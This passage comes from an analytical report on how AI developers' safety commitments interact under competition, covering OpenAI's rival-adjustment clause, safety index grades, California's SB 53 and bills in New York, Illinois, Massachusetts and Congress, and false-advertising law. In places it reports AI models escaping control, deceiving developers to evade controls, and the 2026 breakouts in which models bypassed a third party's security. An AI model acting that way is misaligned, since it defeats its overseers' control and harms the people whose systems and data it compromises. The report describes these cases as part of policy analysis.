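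The clause applies when another frontier developer creates or releases a system at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. A High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

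1. It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than the short version that spread in the press, in which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival is careless. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

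The clause requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so the most careless developer determines how far OpenAI can lower them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless competitor's rate 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all drop to 3. Each could argue that it had barely increased the overall risk because a less protected model was already available, but several weakly protected models give an attacker more chances than one.

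Under another, less-noticed passage in the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including "any public evidence of the safeguards applied", whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this step. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

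OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When it rated Astra on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. Before that rating, when OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical level, it paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The framework slowed the company down in this case, and the clause on rivals seems to have played no part, since in Axios's account OpenAI did not cite competitors' conduct to avoid the delay.

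Google DeepMind's condition is broader than OpenAI's, which requires the company to point to a particular rival's system. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, Google DeepMind reasoned that some protections do society much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A test that depends on the whole industry is harder to apply, because some developer will nearly always be behind on safeguards.

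Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A serious argument for it is that a careful developer that stops while careless ones continue may give up the lead without making anyone safer. In the race model of Han and colleagues, such a developer loses almost everything, and a promise to accept that outcome may not be very believable.

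The argument against this is that if every company waits for the others to stop, none will. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three statements were conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms. The institute also found that these three companies and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause alone, some of them citing competitors' conduct. Its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

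The four companies that weakened similar promises may have imitated each other, or each may have responded independently to the same pressure to keep up. It is similarly hard to tell whether imitation explains the spread of frameworks after 2023. OpenAI's clause leaves less doubt that a rival's lapse could influence the company, because it wrote down the connection in advance.

### Why such a clause needs reliable information

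To use its clause properly, OpenAI would have to know how dangerous a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Paid access would let OpenAI test the model, but not the protections around it, such as monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns or limiting sensitive abilities to trusted customers.

A missing document could therefore mislead a competitor. Competitors could not tell from the absence of a card for Grok 4, for example, whether xAI had no safeguards or had not described them. If a company applying OpenAI's clause wrongly concluded that a rival was careless, it might relax its own protections without good reason, and the rival could then cite that decision as a reason to relax too.

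The company making the judgement would also benefit from concluding that a rival's safeguards are inadequate, because weaker safeguards of its own would be cheaper and annoy fewer customers. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps guard against this bias, since outsiders could examine its evidence. The clause would be much harder to misuse if independent evaluators could confirm a rival's safeguards without revealing its secrets.

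### Did practice converge upward?

The Future of Life Institute has graded developers four times, beginning in November 2024. The institute wants its index to influence them by "creating reputational pressure", so the index is an attempt to make companies compete on safety. The table gives overall grades from the last three editions and, where available, the scores behind them, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

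| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
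| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies scored in both July editions improved, and only xAI fell. OpenAI was 0.54 points behind Anthropic in 2025 and 0.38 behind a year later, while Google DeepMind's gap with Anthropic shrank from 0.88 to 0.65. This is consistent with a slow race to the top. Anthropic's own score hardly changed, and the average for the seven rose only from 1.40 to 1.47 because xAI's fall cancelled most of the others' gains.

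Of the eight companies graded in December 2025, however, four had lower grades by July, three had the same grade and only Meta had a higher one. That December, the Future of Life Institute (2025) also described a growing divide between the top three companies and the rest.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the grades. For the 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts used this evidence to give letter grades against absolute standards. Each expert graded only the areas that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score.

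Replacing one reviewer can affect a company's score under this method. If seven people grade an area and someone one full grade stricter replaces one of them, the score for that area falls by about 0.14 even if the company hasn't changed. The drop is larger with fewer graders. The panel gained one new member in 2026, and OpenAI's total improvement over the year was 0.18.

The institute also added two indicators to the area that covers current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use of AI. A company with military contracts could therefore lose marks in 2026 for something that had no indicator of its own in December. xAI did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, so reviewers had less information about it, although they also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Reviewers may also reasonably expect more from a company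 as its models become more dangerous, in which case an unchanged grade could hide an improvement.

The grades, like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, measure disclosure better than conduct. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the July incidents.

The graders' views matter too. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the approach penalises developers who release their model weights for others to adapt. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in believing this, but five of the nine companies answered it, which suggests that many developers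 care how they compare.

The grades are consistent with some imitation among the top-scoring companies over the year to July 2026. They offer little evidence that the leaders' example is raising standards across the industry, and the companies that retreated from pause pledges are the ones that score best.

### Leading by example without trust

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, thinks the company's attitude to its competitors undermines the race to the top. He joined in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December.

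Zarkesh believes Anthropic's founders sincerely thought the world would be better off if people who understood the dangers of advanced AI were building it. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify safety compromises that keep it at the frontier. Zarkesh counts the dropped pause commitment among these compromises. He also cites a decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which an AI company doesn't store a business customer's data. He attributes Anthropic's reversal of that decision to competitive pressure.

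He then argues that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusted OpenAI to develop AI responsibly, the harder it would be to justify its own speed on safety grounds. Zarkesh writes that he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, and EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him calling his earlier view of Altman "far too cynical".

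Zarkesh concludes that leading people by example is difficult once you have "alienated" them. He is especially worried about negotiations over slowing development, because any agreement will leave room for judgement and each company will have to trust the others to keep to its spirit. He thinks OpenAI made a real concession when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which leading developers normally guard closely. OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same. He concedes that OpenAI may also expect a slowdown based on this measure to benefit it commercially.

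Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, had described something similar in September. Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" that could help justify pushing ahead, but had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Two people who chose to leave are not a representative sample of the staff, though Coxon at least gave up equity to do so.

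In its defense, Anthropic can fairly point out that OpenAI adopted procedures similar to its own in 2025, despite years of rivalry between them. Anthropic also started a search within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. The two companies announced their embedded evaluators about a month apart, although it is hard to say which influenced the other. Zarkesh himself credits Anthropic with valuable research, help with regulation and real sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run, and Amodei gives a longer list.

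Some distrust may also be justified. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons for its suspicion. A company that fully trusted its competitors would have little reason to check their work.

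Zarkesh's objection is strongest where developers have to act together. A company can copy a reporting procedure from a competitor it dislikes because it can judge the document for itself, but it can't safely slow down alongside that competitor unless it believes the competitor is slowing down too. Better verification would help only with what an evaluator can measure. Laws can also require hostile rivals to follow a developer's example. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, whatever they think of Anthropic.

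## Companies backing laws that bind their competitors

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The company argued that without the bill, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, similarly said that it codified voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field".

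Testing a model and writing up the results take staff and time. A developer that does this voluntarily is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, and a week of criticism may not persuade the second developer to start. If a law requires the work from both, the careful developer gives up very little, and its rival can no longer save money by skipping it.

The race model of Han and colleagues gives a rough idea of how heavy the penalty has to be. At a 60% risk of disaster, a developer with a careful rival would do better to be careful too if the fine for cutting corners were more than 10 per round. If the rival is also cutting corners, the fine has to exceed 30.2. If the authorities catch only half the offenders, both thresholds double.

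A law also gets around second-order free riding, because the state does the punishing.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

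OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it was "not a frontier model", meaning roughly that better ones existed. SB 53's definition rules out that excuse because it depends on the computing power used to train a model, not on how the model ranks against others. But developers don't have to publish that figure, so a competitor may be unable to tell whether the law covers a particular model. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify them.

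The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
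- escaped the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models that only its own staff use. California does not set the thresholds or choose the tests, but the developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, so breaking its own published policy breaches state law.

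SB 53 still lets a developer rewrite its safety policy, including by withdrawing a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. But within 30 days of a material change, the developer must publish the new version and a justification.

A company also has some choice over which of its promises are legally binding. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan for California's SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode considers it weaker. If the law requires a company to follow only its compliance plan, the company can keep its more demanding promises in another document, where breaking them is not in itself an offence. SB 53 would still prohibit the company from making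 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough. xAI's six-week delay with Grok 4 would be a violation today if the model and the company's revenue were above the thresholds.

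Google's defence that its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was only "experimental" would be much weaker under this law. The law counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could try to use that exception, but it would be hard to argue that it gave a model to everyone free of charge mainly to evaluate it.

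Competitors will learn less about unreleased models, because developers report the risks from internal use in confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public, presumably including a competitor's staff, can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

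The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the breakouts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in summer 2026 did not trigger the law. These were among the most serious failures of control that any developer had made public, but apparently nobody was hurt.

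SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or rivals, so it will help the state much more than it helps competitors.

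The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Only the Attorney General can sue, so a competitor that spots a breach can do no more than complain. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a leading developer, though a court ruling that it broke its own safety policy might worry its customers and investors more than the fine.

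The next table compares SB 53 with the promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024.

| Voluntary promise | Position under SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Binding, but the developer chooses the thresholds |
| Refuse to develop or deploy a model that would exceed them | Binding only if the developer's own framework includes it |
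| Attack models to find flaws | The developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then do what it described |
| Publish a report with each major model | Binding for catastrophic risk; bias and most other effects on society left out |
| Protect unreleased model weights | The developer must follow its published practices; no minimum standard |
| Share information about risks with governments | Binding for critical incidents and summaries of internal risk |
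| Share information about risks with other companies | Left out |
| Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | Left out |
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Left out |
| Study social risks, and use AI on problems such as cancer | Left out |

### Who wanted SB 53, and in what form

SB 53 was the milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and lawmakers weakened it further before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists amendments intended to satisfy opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and narrowed some incident categories to cover only actual harm. That last change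 may be one reason the 2026 breakouts fell outside the law.

Anthropic was the only leading developer among the registered supporters. None of its main competitors registered a position under its own name, but several trade associations did. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. These three argued in a joint letter that a small company can build a dangerous model, as China's DeepSeek had shown, so a revenue threshold leaves real risks uncovered. They also called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. Their point about small companies is a good one, but it supports covering more developers, which they would probably have objected to even more.

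Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). OpenAI had already made a commitment of each kind. Under this proposal, a company could have satisfied California by agreeing to federal tests, even if it published nothing. The final law includes a much narrower provision: the state may accept federal rules on incident reporting if they are at least substantially equivalent to California's.

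Accounts differ on how much each company shaped the result. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that California and New York passed rules that largely reflect OpenAI's preferences, after substantial input from its lobbyists. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 53, though he has a stake in the bill because Encode sponsored it. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

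In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Anthropic's endorsement of the bill gives this some support, because in it the company asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. However, Anthropic published the endorsement three days after the September amendments and didn't mention that the bill had lost its audits.

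In August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety laws. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The change would bind OpenAI, whose own models had just done what the amendment describes, as well as Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed similar failures.

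### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to have a safety policy and report incidents. The version lawmakers passed was stricter in some respects, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

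Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act late that year after negotiating changes. OpenAI had pressed her to match California's law without going beyond it, according to Terms.Law (2026), while Anthropic supported the act. Both companies could claim some success. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the signed act's maximum fine at $3 million, for repeat violations, but the act kept the 72-hour deadline.

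The two companies opposed each other more directly over Illinois Senate Bill 3444 in 2026. OpenAI backed the bill, which would have given it legal protection if its models caused large-scale harm, and Anthropic lobbied against it, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, which cites a report in Wired. A liability shield works in the opposite way to the mechanism behind SB 53. A careless developer that won't have to pay for the damage it causes saves less money by taking precautions, so a careful competitor is at a greater disadvantage. SB 3444 doesn't seem to have become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state frontier laws includes only a different Illinois bill, SB 315.

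Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of SB 315, Illinois's frontier AI bill, and that OpenAI did so because it wanted a national standard for the most capable models. The bill adds a yearly audit by an independent third party to rules like those California and New York had adopted. Lawmakers passed it in May 2026, and it was law by August.

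OpenAI's support surprised even Calvin, who had expected it to push for the New York and California rules without audits. Audits are a real burden for OpenAI as well as its rivals, and the company accepted them two months before the Hugging Face incident made stricter rules harder to oppose.

### The Massachusetts bill

This agreement ended in Massachusetts. Just after midnight on 24 July 2026, the state Senate passed a $575 million economic development package with AI rules attached, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules would require three kinds of check, set out in Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026):

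1. The developer publishes a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. It covers released models and any internal ones that are materially more capable.
2. An independent auditor checks every year whether the developer has complied with most of its other duties.
3. An outside evaluator assesses each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, with access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents.

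Illinois auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own policy, while the Massachusetts evaluators would judge whether the developer's models are dangerous even if it had followed that policy. They would also have to say whether they disagreed with the developer's risk report, and publish their findings within 30 days of delivering them. The state could not use those findings to halt development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

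The bill only partly addresses evaluators' dependence on the companies they judge. It would bar evaluators from being financially dependent on the developer, but would let the developer pay them at market rates if no other funding exists and the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Attorney General would write standards for evaluators and look into licensing them.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. OpenAI and Google opposed the provision, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) had already objected to a House proposal for annual audits alone, saying it raised "significant practical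 and implementation concerns".

Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI argued that the reviews would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. But the bill sets a timetable for evaluations and does not require developers to wait for one before releasing a model. Any delay would come from giving evaluators access and answering their questions about three times a year, which could be a serious burden if the same specialists also prepare new models for release.

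Anthropic would have to change less than most developers. It already publishes risk reports and lets METR review them, and in October it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Still, covering every category of catastrophic risk every 120 days would probably require more outside evaluation than it has now, and Anthropic would lose some control over the terms.

The provision may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House passed its version of the package without any AI rules. In early December, negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a common text, having started on 30 July. The bill dies if the chambers don't pass a common text by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

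### Stricter laws or matching laws

Politico and Terms.Law both contrast Anthropic's strategy with OpenAI's. Anthropic wants each state to be able to go further than the last, which would raise the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI wants "reverse federalism", Chris Lehane's term for states copying one another until they have created a national standard without Congress.

Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Many privacy advocates thought those laws heavily favoured the industry, partly because they didn't let people sue over violations. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that state laws should all cover published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" and thought states should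 leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have more resources and access to classified systems.

Matching state laws let a small regulator learn from another state's experience and spare developers from preparing several slightly different documents about the same model. But laws can differ without conflicting. A company with 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York can report to both within 72 hours. Because developers generally publish one card and one framework for everyone, a single strict state can also improve what the public learns elsewhere. This makes Anthropic's strategy promising, but it also means that a badly designed rule in one state could be a nuisance nationwide.

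The common standard can also rise. In August 2025 Lehane asked California to accept other agreements in place of its own requirements, and by July 2026 he considered independent audits essential. OpenAI had changed its position considerably in 11 months, but it went only as far as the Illinois standard and then asked Massachusetts not to go further.

### The federal contest

Congress could preempt all these state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried a narrower approach in June 2026 with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

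The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft largely followed the state laws, including their definition of a large frontier developer, which in California starts at $500 million in revenue. The draft added a separate $50 million floor for other frontier developers, so a very small company with a powerful model would be exempt. A licensed independent organisation would audit each large developer within a year and every six months after that, judging whether it had complied and whether its safeguards were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were the laws most clearly at risk.

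A developer could like this bargain because it would replace several sets of rules with one, or because it would subject every large competitor to stricter audits than any state then required. OpenAI called the draft "a productive step forward". Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that Anthropic asked Congress on 10 June not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, which the company said should require independent safety tests of the most powerful models.

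Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in late July. It tied coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to one sponsor's statement in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption and strengthened the audits.

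Many specialists who had disliked the draft preferred the new version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but thought passing it would be a "heavy lift". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise compiled by the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, so it omits the bill's opponents.

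Anthropic then damaged its reputation as the defender of state laws when a draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz called the draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin said some of the language seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments. He also thought the draft set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block development or deployment.

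Anthropic had always been willing to trade state laws for a rigorous federal one, so the draft doesn't flatly contradict its position in June. The disagreement is over whether the draft was rigorous enough. But Anthropic was also backing the Massachusetts bill, and its own draft might have overridden parts of that bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but stood by its overall record.

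Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act had apparently not become law by early December. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill has supporters in both parties, so it could well return, but the new majority may want different terms on preemption. President Trump, who wants federal law to supersede state rules, would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

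### Election spending and the companies' positions

People and companies in the industry have also spent money on elections. Politico reported in May 2026 that Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. Committees backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for California's legislature. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, but the spending may still worry a state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill. The figures stop in May and leave out groups that campaigned for stricter rules.

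The last column of the table below is a judgement of who would have to change, based on what each company was already doing when it took its position. "Both" means the company and its rivals.

| Measure and status in early December 2026 | Company and position | Whose conduct it would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California: in force | Anthropic: for | Mainly rivals'; Anthropic already published similar documents but now risks fines |
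| SB 53, California: in force | OpenAI: wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance | On OpenAI's terms, its own very little; rivals' only if they had made no such commitment |
| Amendment to SB 53 on models in training: proposed | OpenAI: for | Both |
| RAISE Act, New York: signed | Anthropic: for | Both, modestly, through faster incident reports |
| RAISE Act, New York: signed | OpenAI: wanted it to match California | On OpenAI's terms, neither by much beyond SB 53 |
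| SB 3444, Illinois: apparently not law | OpenAI: for; Anthropic: against | Both, by weakening the financial reason for caution |
| SB 315, Illinois: law | Anthropic and OpenAI: for | Both, through annual audits |
| Massachusetts evaluations: in negotiation until 5 January | Anthropic: for | Both, but rivals' more |
| Massachusetts evaluations: in negotiation until 5 January | OpenAI and Google: against | Both |
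| Great American AI Act: replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act, apparently not passed | OpenAI: favourable to many provisions; Anthropic: preemption only with a rigorous federal law | Both, through audits every six months under the June draft |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill: leaked, not law | Anthropic: shared it with Congress | Both, but it would also free both from some state rules |

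## Complaints to courts and regulators, and the limits antitrust law sets

Under SB 53 a competitor can only complain to the state, but older American laws let regulators, and sometimes competitors, challenge false claims about products. These laws can apply to safety promises because a company that uses one to win customers is making a claim about its product.

| Law | Who can sue | What they have to show | What a competitor can do |
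| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising | A business whose sales or reputation the claim harmed | A false or misleading factual claim in advertising that mattered to buyers | Sue |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An unfair or deceptive practice | Complain to the agency, which need not act |
| State consumer-protection laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law | State attorneys general and, in many states, private parties who lost money | Usually an unfair, deceptive or unlawful practice | Complain, or sue if it qualifies |
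| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | A large developer failed to publish, report or follow its own framework | Complain |

Investors can also sue if they bought a company's shares relying on a materially false statement. They have been able to bring such claims against Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026.

### What a rival would have to prove

The Lanham Act is mainly a trademark law, but it also forbids companies to misrepresent the nature, characteristics or qualities of goods, services or commercial activities in advertising. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs a commercial interest in its sales or reputation and an injury that flows directly from the deception. Competitors can therefore often sue under this law, but disappointed customers can't.

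Suppose that Company A tells business customers on its sales page that it "tests every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release". Company B hires one of A's former engineers and learns that A released its latest model three weeks before the tests began. B would have to prove the following:

1. **A stated a fact.** "We test every frontier model before release" is a fact, because a court can check it. "We take safety seriously" is what lawyers call puffery, a boast too vague to be true or false.
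2. **A said it in advertising.** A sales page qualifies. A pledge to the White House or a research paper might not, unless A's sales staff also used it to win business.
3. **The statement was false or misleading.** If A ran no tests before release, it was literally false. If A ran a few quick ones, B would have to argue that customers understood "tests" to mean more than that.
4. **It deceived buyers, or tended to.** Courts commonly presume this when a claim is literally false. For a claim that is only misleading, B would normally need evidence, such as a survey of A's customers.
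5. **It was material,** meaning that it was likely to influence a purchase.
6. **It injured B, or was likely to.** The best evidence would be a customer that chose A over B and gave A's testing as a reason.

B would also have to show that the claim reached interstate commerce, which is easy with a website.

On the third point, A could reuse two arguments that developers have already made. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", and Google treated a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment even though anyone could use it. B would have to show that A's customers read the words differently.

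A case can fail for lack of materiality even when the advertising misled people. In 2000 a federal appeals court overturned Pizza Hut's win against Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court considered the slogan puffery on its own. It accepted that some of Papa John's advertisements had turned the slogan into a misleading claim of fact, but found no proof that this affected what people bought. B would face a similar problem if A's customers had chosen the model for its price and coding ability. Testimony from a bank that asks every supplier about safety testing would help B much more than testimony from those customers.

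A lawsuit is attractive because it can give B access to evidence. If B's case survived A's first attempt to have it dismissed, B could demand A's test logs and internal messages and question A's staff under oath. The judge might let only B's outside lawyers see the most sensitive documents, but they would still learn far more than a rival can from a system card.

However, A could make the same demands of B, which would be a serious risk for B if its own testing had gaps. A might also countersue over B's advertising. A could accuse B of obtaining trade secrets from the former engineer, and SB 53's whistleblower protection wouldn't cover the engineer's disclosure.

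If B won, the court could order A to stop making the claim and to pay damages or hand over profits. It probably wouldn't order A to test its models, and A could stop making the claim by deleting one sentence from its website. The Lanham Act is useful because it prohibits companies from misrepresenting their safety work, but it doesn't require them to do that work, so a developer that had never advertised its testing wouldn't be liable under the Act for failing to test.

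A cheaper option for B is to complain to the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry. The division hears complaints from competitors and expects the advertiser to substantiate its claims, so B would need much less inside evidence. The process is voluntary, but if a company refuses to take part, the division can refer it to the FTC.

### What regulators can do that a rival can't

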